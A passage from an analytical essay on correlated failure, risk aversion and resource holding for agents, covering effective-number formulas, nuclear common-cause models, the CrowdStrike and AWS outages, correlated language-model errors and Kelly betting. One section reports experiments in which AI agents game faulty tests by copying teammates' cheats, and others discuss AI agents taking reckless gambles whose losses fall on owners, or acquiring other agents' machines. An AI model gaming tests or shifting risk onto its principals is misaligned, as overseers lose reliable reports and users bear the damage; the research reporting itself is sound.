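For a machine with a 5 percent chance of breaking, σ² is 0.0475. With 100 machines, the formula gives the variances from the earlier example, 4.75 when ρ is 0 and 475 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.1, the variance is about 52 and the standard deviation is 7.2 machines.

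The average loss per unit has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For m independent units it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent units that would offer the same protection:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between unit failures is 0.1, 100 units give about as much protection as 9 independent units. As the number of units grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so no number of these units can give more protection than 10 independent ones.

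| Units held | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

Correlated failure removes much of the advantage of size. At a correlation of 0.1, an agent with 10,000 machines still expects to lose 500, but the standard deviation is about 690, compared with 22 if the machines failed independently. As a fraction of the expected loss, 690 is hardly better than the standard deviation for 100 machines at the same correlation.

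Even a tiny correlation matters when there are enough units. The jump in Backblaze's drive failures in the second quarter of 2026 was far too big to be chance if drives failed independently. If failures in a given quarter had a correlation of just 0.0005 between drives, the same jump would be about one standard deviation.

The effective number measures only variance, and two sets of machines with the same variance can have very different chances of total loss. Suppose a shared defect stops all 100 machines about once in 190 years, and each machine otherwise has a 4.5 percent chance of breaking in a given year. Each machine's overall chance of breaking is then 5 percent, and the correlation is 0.1. Both figures are the same if there is no shared defect but one year in ten is hot, with a failure rate of 26 percent instead of the usual 2.7 percent. With hot years instead of a defect, the chance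 of losing every machine in a given year is about one in 10^60. An agent that mainly fears losing everything therefore needs to know why its machines fail together, because the correlation is the same in both cases.

### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers at nuclear plants often have to estimate the chance that a pump and its backup both fail. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The model divides each part's total chance of failure, Q, into a part that is its own, (1 − β)Q, and a part that it shares with the whole group, βQ. Two parts both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails by itself:

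chance that both fail ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose each of two parts fails with probability 0.001, and 5 percent of failures have a shared cause that disables both. The chance of losing both to a shared cause is 0.00005, and the chance of losing both to separate failures is about 0.0000009. If all failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.000001, so the shared cause makes losing both about 50 times as likely.

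A third part adds little protection because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. It lowers the chance of losing everything from about 0.000051 to 0.00005, whereas it would cut that chance a thousandfold if failures were independent. For rare failures, β, the fraction of failures that are shared, is almost the same as the correlation ρ. If 5 percent of failures are shared, the effective number of parts can't rise above about 20, however many are added.

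The weakness of the beta-factor model is its assumption that a common cause always disables the whole group. The NRC says that plant operators have largely replaced it with a more detailed model, and the NRC's own assessments use the alpha-factor model, which separately estimates how often a failure involves one part, two parts and so on. Suppose 5 percent of the failure events in a group of three involve more than one part, and 2 percent involve all three. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.00002, less than half of what the beta-factor model gives.

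Records from US nuclear plants support the more detailed approach. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 405 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020 and class only 69 as complete. For one common type of failure in pairs of motor-driven pumps, they estimate that about 1 percent of failure events disable both pumps. At a failure probability of 0.001, that would make a double failure about 12 times as likely as under independence. The share depends on the cause, rising to about 3.5 percent for environmental causes such as heat or debris, which tend to affect neighbouring pumps alike.

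Common-cause events at these plants also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. This suggests that operators can do a lot about shared causes, although we can't tell from the totals whether common causes became a smaller share of all failures. Ma and colleagues point out that the remaining risk is getting harder to estimate because so few events are left to count.

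Differences between parts help less than they might seem to if the parts share a component. The NRC handbook mentions a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant in which pumps driven by electric motors and by steam turbines both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

### When spreading makes losses worse

In the cases so far, spreading holdings across more units has helped less than expected but has never done harm. It can do harm when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. Such losses are often described by a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is roughly x^(−α) for large x, where α is called the tail index. A smaller α means extreme losses are more common, and if α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

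Suppose an agent replaces one large plant with n small ones that have independent accidents, and each accident does 1/n as much damage as it would have done at the large plant. For one small plant to cause a loss above x, its accident must be of a kind that would have cost more than nx at the large plant. The chance of that is (nx)^(−α), and there are n plants where it could happen. With power-law losses, a huge total almost always comes from a single huge accident, so

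chance of a total loss above x ≈ n × (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) × x^(−α)

If α is 2, ten small plants together have a tenth of the large plant's chance of causing a very large loss. If α is 1, splitting makes no difference. If α is 0.65, the ten small plants are more than twice as likely as the large one to cause such a loss, because the extra chances of an accident outweigh the smaller damage from each.

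The economist Rustam Ibragimov proved a result of this kind for stable distributions in 2005. Chen and Wang review this work and their own later results in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024). For certain power-law losses with α of 1 or less, spreading raises the chance of exceeding every threshold. Any agent that prefers smaller losses should then avoid spreading, whatever its attitude to risk. According to *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019), if an agent in such a case divides a fixed investment among n independent assets, its total loss grows roughly as n^(1/α − 1). With α at 0.5, splitting the investment a hundred ways makes the typical loss a hundred times as large.

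Estimates of α this low are fairly common. Chen and Wang list studies that estimate it at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. The conclusion reverses for gains. Returns from some technological innovations also seem to have a tail index below 1, so an agent that wants larger gains should spread its bets across as many of them as possible.

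Chen and Wang accept that no real loss is infinite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better over the range that matters. For an agent's holdings, whether spreading risk helps depends on what limits the loss. If the agent can lose only the machine that breaks, the loss has a finite average, and spreading it over independent machines of the same kind never hurts a risk-averse agent. Spreading can hurt if an accident can destroy far more than the part that caused it, so that the only limit is everything the agent owns. Splitting the holdings can then raise even the expected loss. Heavy tails are therefore a concern mainly when damage can spread, and much less for ordinary breakage.

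### Two large shared failures

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million systems got stuck restarting. According to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*, the outage took television stations off air, disrupted air travel, and led hospitals to cancel appointments.

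CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the update's new rules for detecting attacks and the software on customers' computers. The rules' format had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its list and crashed. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

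CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule and used it several times without trouble. But its tests also accepted anything in the last field, and the program that checked new rules shared the rule's wrong assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so it missed the error. These computers were spread across many owners and places, which would have limited the damage from a fire but not from a faulty file that they all received.

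CrowdStrike named the lack of a staged rollout as one of the problems. If the company had sent the file to 1 percent of the 8 million affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 80,000. A staged rollout leaves the defect in place but limits how many machines it reaches before somebody notices. The damage was mostly temporary, since about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online ten days later.

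The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, on October 19 and 20, 2025 began in a deliberately redundant system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program writes new versions of a list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three copies of a second program, in separate data-centre zones, put the latest version into use.

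One of the three copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was new when it started, but by the time it finished, that list was out of date, and it overwrote a newer one. A second copy was deleting old lists at the time and deleted the one that had just gone into use. This left the database in Northern Virginia without any address, and the automatic system couldn't repair the error, so engineers had to do it by hand. Having three copies protected the service from the loss of any one, but this fault could arise only because more than one was running.

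Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts it at more than 15 and lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts expired before it could finish them, which created more work and brought it to a standstill. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because the network around it wasn't ready. Servers already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones, so an agent that planned to replace failed machines on demand would have found the replacements unavailable.

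Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia fell behind. But distance didn't help some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, who couldn't log in anywhere in the world for over an hour because a defect sent their login requests to Northern Virginia. An agent that scatters its holdings, as Omohundro expects, would have to find hidden dependencies like this one before it could treat the locations as independent.

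### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI agent might hold copies of itself or of other models and use them to check each other's work. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same learned parameters, so they presumably share most of their errors. Even models from different companies share many errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared how several hundred models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, with 71 models, the two matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or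 had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their makers and architectures were different.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A few questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case two models that answered correctly would both be marked wrong. These mislabeled questions might account for part of the higher agreement among accurate models. But neither explanation would help an agent that relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors, since the second model needs to reject tempting wrong answers.

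Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the effective-number formula to this problem. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one.

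Some items are harder than others, which would make even unrelated judges fail on the same ones. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, but this explained only 7 percent of the gap, or 13.5 percent with finer groups. Human disagreement may not capture everything that makes an item hard for a model, so shared difficulty could explain more of the gap than this.

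A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

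### Cheating that spreads between copies

In these studies, each model answered separately. Copies that work as a team can also influence one another, which may raise the average number of failures as well as their correlation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of a single OpenAI model. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

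Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with labels showing whether each one had passed an automatic check.

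Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only its label, which is better evidence of what caused the copying. Agents copied an accepted cheat much more often than a rejected one. But in one experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

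One explanation is that agents take the label as permission to cheat. Another is that they learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Both probably play a part. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When agents working alone with no cheat in view were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents cheated 44 percent of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2 percent of the time otherwise, though neighbours might sometimes cheat for the same reason without influencing each other.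 In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, so cheating can start without an example to copy.

If all the copies in a team read the same record, influence of this kind can make losses grow faster than the size of the team. Suppose each copy has a 7 percent chance of cheating by itself, and one accepted cheat is enough to turn nearly all the others. A team of 4 has about a 25 percent chance of producing at least one cheat, and a team of 100 is almost certain to. The expected fraction of bad work therefore rises with team size, until it levels off when almost every copy is cheating. Splitting the copies into separate teams with separate records would limit the damage.

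Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the large networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But when agents solved two problems in one conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. New copies given only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time, so starting a new copy removed most of the effect.

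These tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Evidence from less controlled settings is harder to interpret. The news site tbreak reports that in a swarm of 100 agents, an exploit shared by one agent helped clear 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes, although about 24 percent of the agents audited the fake solutions, warned others or protested. In another incident, agents exchanged ways to cheat on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour.

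### Whether identical copies count as one holding

For most purposes, a hundred identical copies are more than one holding. A hundred copies on a hundred servers can do about a hundred times as much work as one, and a fire in one building destroys only the copies in that building. Identical copies also don't always make the same choices. In Vaid's experiments, copies of one model working alone with the same rules mostly behaved honestly, but a few cheated.

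Suppose each copy has a 5 percent chance a year of losing its server, independently of the others, and a flaw in the model has a 1 percent chance a year of disabling every copy. An agent with 100 copies expects about 94 to survive the year, so it can reasonably count them separately when estimating its average output. The correlation between copies is about 0.16, which makes the effective number of independent copies about 6. The chance of losing all 100 is about 1 percent, and adding a thousand more would hardly reduce it, because a hundred copies are no more likely to survive the flaw than one.

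An agent could replace some of the copies with a different model to reduce shared failures, but it may then have more failures on average. In the Colombian law test, an agent that used the vote of all 15 models instead of its best model's answers would have made about two-thirds more errors.

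## How risk-neutral and risk-averse agents respond

Suppose an agent holds 100 units that are completely safe, and can expand to 200 for free. Expanding would tie everything it owns into one system, with a 10 percent chance that a shared failure destroys all but 10 units. On average, the agent would end up with 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10 = 181 units.

A risk-neutral agent accepts the expansion, because 181 is more than 100. An agent with logarithmic utility, which gains the same utility from every doubling of its holdings, accepts too, although it values the expansion at only about 148 units. A more cautious agent, whose utility is −1/w when it holds w units, values the expansion at about 69 units and refuses. This agent would lose 18 times as much utility by falling from 100 units to 10 as it would gain by rising from 100 to 200.

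| Agent | Utility | Value of expanding | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | w | 181 | 53% |
| Logarithmic | log w | 148 | 23% |
| Cautious | −1/w | 69 | 5% |

The cautious agent is not an extreme case. Ziemba (2016) writes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that the economist Paul Samuelson thought −1/w fitted stock market data well.

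Suppose barriers protect the original 100 units, so a failure can destroy only the new ones. An agent that expands then ends up with either 200 units or 100, and all three agents accept, as the dominance result implies. They also accept if the same failure already threatened the original units and would have left 5 of them, because expanding then gives the agent 200 units instead of 100 without a failure and 10 instead of 5 with one. So when expansion is free, the spread of outcomes matters only if expanding endangers something the agent would otherwise have kept.

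An agent that has to pay for the protected expansion also puts its existing holdings at risk. At a price of 70 units, it ends up with either 130 or 30. The risk-neutral agent values this at 120 and the logarithmic agent at about 112, so both still accept. The cautious agent values it at about 98 and refuses.

An agent could also expose only some of its holdings. Suppose each exposed unit has a 90 percent chance of becoming two units and otherwise shrinks to a tenth of a unit, while the rest stay behind barriers. The risk-neutral agent exposes all 100 units, the logarithmic agent 90 and the cautious agent about 56. The cautious agent values this smaller gamble at 128 units, although it refused to gamble all its holdings.

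### Absolute and relative risk aversion

Whether an agent grows bolder or more timid as it gets richer depends on how its utility curve bends. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 article, developed a measure of this, and the economist Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same one independently. Let u′(w) be the extra utility from a little more wealth, and u″(w) the rate at which u′ changes. Then

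absolute risk aversion = −u″(w)/u′(w)

relative risk aversion = w × absolute risk aversion

To avoid a small risk, an agent would give up roughly half its absolute risk aversion times the variance.

All three agents in the example have constant relative risk aversion: 0 for the risk-neutral agent, 1 for the logarithmic agent and 2 for the cautious agent. Each agent exposes the same fraction of its holdings however much it has, so the cautious agent would expose about 5,600 units if it had 10,000. But the cautious agent becomes more willing to take a risk of fixed size as its holdings grow. It refuses a coin toss that wins 60 units or loses 50 if it has fewer than 600 units, and accepts if it has more.

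An agent with constant absolute risk aversion has utility −e^(−aw), with a fixed. If a is 0.02, this agent exposes about 61 units whether it has 100 or 10,000, and it refuses the coin toss at every size. It would accept the original offer to go from 100 units to 200, because it values the expansion at about 116 units. If it had 1,000 units and the offer were ten times as large, it would refuse, because it would value the expansion at about 215 units.

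An agent with constant absolute risk aversion can have a best size even when expected loss is only proportional to holdings. Suppose each machine produces one unit a year and needs half a unit of upkeep in advance, and a single defect has a 5 percent chance of stopping every machine. If the agent's coefficient of risk aversion, a, is 0.02, its best number of machines is about 147, however rich it is. The cautious agent's best number is about 1.25 machines for each unit in its reserves, so it adds machines as it gets richer. If the machines failed independently, the agent with constant absolute risk aversion would have no best size, because each further machine would be worth adding.

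Independent breakage matters little to an agent with constant relative risk aversion. With 100 machines that each have a 5 percent chance of failing, the cautious agent would give up about 0.05 machines to be certain of keeping the average number of survivors. With 10,000 machines the amount is still about 0.05, because the variance is 100 times as large but the agent's absolute risk aversion is one hundredth as large.

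### Risks the agent already carries

An agent whose existing holdings can break faces background risk, which is risk it bears whatever it decides about a new gamble. Suppose the cautious agent has 100 units and is offered a coin toss that wins 15 or loses 10. It accepts, because it values its position with the toss at about 101 units. Now suppose an unrelated event is equally likely to add 50 units to its holdings or remove 50. The agent values its position at 75 units without the toss and about 74.6 with it, so it refuses. The toss is less attractive now because losing 10 units does much more harm to an agent that is already down to 50.

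Background risk makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent. An unrelated background risk also makes no difference to an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, which judges a coin toss the same way at every level of wealth.

A background risk of a defect that would halve everything the agent owns, including whatever it had just won, doesn't change the cautious agent's choice, because the defect scales all outcomes equally and an agent with constant relative risk aversion ignores scale. So the prospect of breakage makes this agent warier of new risks mainly when the possible loss is a fixed amount. It may also make the agent want larger reserves, which economists call precautionary saving.

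### Taking the same gamble many times

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson attacked a version of the idea that a large agent will disregard risk because its many gambles average out. He had offered some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

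Samuelson proved that anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to should also refuse the series. Such an agent would rather skip the last of the 100 bets however the first 99 turned out, so it prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The low probability of losing money overall doesn't make the series acceptable, because the rare losses can be very large.

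The condition about wealth is hard to meet. A logarithmic agent refuses the single bet only if it has less than $200, and the cautious agent only if it has less than $400. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion meets the condition if it is averse enough to refuse the bet at all.

A person can also refuse one bet and accept a hundred without violating expected utility theory. Suppose each dollar below someone's present wealth counts 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. A single bet is then worth −25, but a hundred are worth almost the full 5,000, since the total is very unlikely to be negative. Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem to cases where the bets become acceptable at higher incomes. A later reply, *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999), describes two camps. Some researchers extend Samuelson's condition, while others think it wrong-headed to refuse a long series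 of good bets.

Samuelson's more useful point for holdings is that adding risks differs from subdividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. Sharing the ships among more owners makes each owner safer. Samuelson's colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which divide the original risk into a hundred independent parts.

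An agent that replaces one large machine with a hundred small ones subdivides its risk. Buying 99 more large machines instead would add to its risk, even if the fraction of machines it loses becomes more predictable.

### The Kelly rule

When an agent reinvests its winnings, gains and losses multiply instead of adding. Suppose the agent with 100 units gets the offer to expand every year and always exposes all its holdings, which double in a good year and fall by nine-tenths in a bad one. After 20 years it has, on average, about 142,000 times what it started with, but the median is only about 2,600 times. Nine-tenths of the average comes from the 12 percent chance of no failure in all 20 years.

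The Bell Labs researcher John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied how a gambler with inside information should bet. If the gambler wins an even-money bet with probability q, betting everything each time maximizes expected capital, which grows by a factor of 2q per bet. But a gambler who keeps doing this indefinitely is certain to go broke. Betting a fraction 2q − 1 of the capital each time maximizes its long-run growth rate. If q is 60 percent, that fraction is 20 percent, and the capital grows by about 2 percent per bet in the long run.

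Kelly's rule amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of capital at every bet, so in the expansion example an agent following it exposes 90 percent. Kelly's reason is that growth rates add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insists that the rule has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest, Kelly would recommend maximizing expected winnings. An agent whose machines build more machines resembles the reinvesting gambler, while an agent that uses up its machines' output each year is closer to the gambler with a weekly dollar.

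*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment that found a similar switch in people. Their choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gains and losses were added to it.

Samuelson objected that the Kelly rule maximizes expected utility only for agents with logarithmic utility. Kelly had already conceded that in a game of fixed length, the best bet depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. A Kelly bettor will almost certainly get ahead of someone who bets any other fixed fraction, and eventually stay ahead, but this doesn't help an agent that cares most about the few cases where things go badly.

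Ziemba, who recommends the Kelly rule for many purposes, accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct. He reports a simulation in which a bettor with 1,000 made 700 bets, each with an average return of 14 percent on the stake. Kelly betting multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 of 1,000 runs, but it failed to make a profit in about 130, and one run ended with 18. When the bettor staked half as much, only 46 runs failed to make a profit and none ended below 145, but the median outcome fell from 17,269 to 8,043.

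In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) work out the best long-run policy for agents with different utility functions who choose one policy at the start and keep to it. When relative risk aversion is below 1, the best policy depends on rare histories with unusually many good years, and when it is above 1, on rare histories with unusually many bad ones. The best policy depends on a typical history only when relative risk aversion is exactly 1, which is the case of logarithmic utility.

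Each of these agents behaves like a Kelly bettor who misjudges how often failures happen. The cautious agent, which exposes 56 percent of its holdings, makes the same choice as a Kelly bettor who thinks failures happen in 26 percent of years instead of 10. The cautious agent knows the true rate, but failure years weigh so heavily in its expected utility that it acts as if they were more common.

Correlation over time matters for the same reason. If one bad year makes another more likely, long runs of them become more common even when the average number of bad years stays the same. Eden and colleagues show that this makes an agent with relative risk aversion above 1 worse off.

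They also prove that over a long enough period, an agent with constant relative risk aversion wouldn't sacrifice any fixed part of its growth rate to learn how many bad years lie ahead. It already plans for the one frequency of bad years that dominates its expected utility. This result is about forecasting how often failures will happen. It doesn't imply that monitoring is worthless, because monitoring shows which machine has just broken.

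### Putting more weight on bad outcomes

In all of these cases, an agent is risk-averse because extra resources add less and less utility. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory leaves out another kind of risk aversion. Alice and Bob both prefer $50 to a coin toss between $0 and $100, but for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values a second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing.

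To represent Bob, Buchak starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability p. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money values the coin toss at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25. The same agent values expanding from 100 units to 200 at 10 + 0.81 × 190, or about 164, and accepts it.

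This kind of risk aversion doesn't fade as an agent gets richer. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse a coin toss that loses $100 or gains $110, whatever their wealth. If they maximize expected utility, they must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize, which seems absurd. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² also refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, but it would risk $1,000 for a prize of more than $3,000.

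Like Samuelson's colleague, the same agent would refuse a single toss to win $200 or lose $100, which it values at −$25, but accept a hundred of them together, which it values at about $4,150. Its risk aversion therefore gives it a reason to prefer independent holdings, even though its utility is linear. It values 100 machines that fail independently at about 93.8 working machines, and 100 that share a defect at 90.25.

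In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) replies that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Even if that is right, we still need to know whether an agent resembles Alice or Bob to predict what it will do as its holdings grow.

### Risk-neutral about the goal, risk-averse in resources

Alice's caution comes from what money can do for her. An agent can be risk-averse about resources for the same reason while being risk-neutral about its goal. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot only wants to win as many games as possible on average. It wins 50 percent of its games with 10 machines, 90 percent with 100 and 94 percent with 200. If it tried to expand from 100 machines to 200, with a 10 percent chance of falling to 10, it would win 89.6 percent of its games on average. That is less than the 90 percent it already wins, so it should refuse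 to expand, even though expanding would give it 181 machines on average.

A different goal can have the opposite effect. If an agent has 100 machines but needs 200 to do the one thing it cares about, the 100 are useless to it, and it should try to expand even if failure is very likely. So an agent's attitude to risky holdings depends partly on how useful resources are at each level, and it may shift between caution and recklessness as the agent's holdings change.

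The threat of having to stop can also change how a risk-neutral agent treats risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of rounds. The rewards also go into a budget, and the agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero. Stopping early means losing all future rewards, which favours caution. But the agent can't lose more than it has, so a loss bigger than its budget is no worse for it than one that just empties the budget.

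In their example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer a user with limited patience. A vague answer always earns 1 point. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of earning 10 points and otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of earning 10 points and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. An assistant with a large budget gives moderate answers because they have the highest average.

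Suppose instead that the agent has 10 points and one round left. It can lose at most 10 points, so the moderate answer is worth 8 and the detailed answer 9. It therefore picks the detailed answer, even though that answer has the worst possible outcome. If it had 500 rounds left, a 5 percent chance of having to stop would put thousands of points of future reward at risk, and it would do better to give vague answers until it had built up a reserve.

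Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral, while one with a small budget tends to be cautious when it has a long future and reckless when it has little time left. The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and perfect rationality, so it applies most directly to agents that can calculate their chances of survival. It also assumes that the agent gains nothing after it stops. An agent that expected others to carry on its work would have less reason for caution.

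They also gave a simple version of the problem to five language models. The model has $1 and three rounds, and in each round it can take $1 for certain or toss a coin to win or lose $10. Tossing the coin first gives an expected final total of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. Three reasoning models from early 2025 chose the coin when told to think for as long as they needed, and the dollar when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which did not have extended reasoning, chose the dollar.

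With ten rounds, the dollar is the better first choice, and all five models chose it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least, did so for a poor reason. It reasoned as if it would have to pay the full $10 after losing the toss, which the rules made impossible. Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't present these few trials as statistical evidence, but the trials suggest that a model may need to reason at some length before it finds the reckless option.

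The recklessness is a bigger problem when somebody else has to cover the losses the assistant can't. If the assistant's last answer does 100 points of damage and the assistant has only 10, its owner or user bears the other 90. Raising the penalty to 1,000 wouldn't change the assistant's choice, because it would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the owner has to make a safer action more rewarding instead, and that this may be impossible if every available action could lead to the same bad outcome.

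## Why breakage can make an agent want more

An agent that needs 100 working machines can manage with 100 if they never break, but it needs more if they do. Breakage can therefore be a reason to gather resources as well as to avoid them.

### Spares and shared reserves

Suppose each of the 100 machines has an independent 5 percent chance of failing during the year, and the agent keeps spares in a store where they don't wear out. It expects to need five spares, but five would be too few in 38 percent of years. Ten are enough in 98.9 percent of years, and eleven in 99.6 percent. An agent with 10,000 machines needs about 550 spares to be 99 percent sure of having enough. Its reserve is 5.5 percent of its holdings, compared with about 10 percent for the smaller agent.

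Both agents keep 5 percent spare to cover average losses. To cover bad luck as well, the smaller agent needs about five extra spares and the larger one only about 50, because the standard deviation of losses grows with the square root of the number of machines. A hundred small agents would therefore need at least 1,000 spares in total to get the protection one large agent gets from 550. This gives an agent some reason to take over other agents' machines, although the small agents could make the same saving by sharing a store of spares.

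Keeping spares is similar to keeping stock in a shop, because each breakdown creates demand for one spare. Bimpikis and Markakis describe a classic result from 1979 in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*. If n shops have independent demand that follows a bell curve, supplying them all from one warehouse divides the cost of shortages and unsold stock by √n.

Pooling saves less when demand at different shops rises and falls together. In *Aggregation of Uncertainty and Multivariate Dependence* (2003), Corbett and Rajaram give a formula in which pooling divides the cost by the square root of the effective number of independent shops. With 100 shops, pooling divides the cost by 10 if demand is independent and by about 3 if the correlation is 0.1, but saves nothing if the correlation is 1. They also show that positive dependence makes pooling less valuable for many distributions other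 than the bell curve.

Pooling saves less when demand can be extreme, even if the shops are independent. Bimpikis and Markakis find that for a class of heavy-tailed distributions with a tail index α between 1 and 2, pooling n shops divides the cost by n^((α−1)/α). If α is 1.2, a figure they cite for book sales at Amazon, pooling 100 shops cuts the cost by only about half.

Correlation can also make an agent want far more spares. The machines from the earlier example that fail much more often in one hot year out of ten have a failure correlation of 0.1. An agent with 100 of these machines needs about 31 spares to be 99 percent sure of having enough, and an agent with 10,000 needs about 2,600. The larger agent's reserve is 26 percent of its holdings, not much less than the smaller agent's 31 percent.

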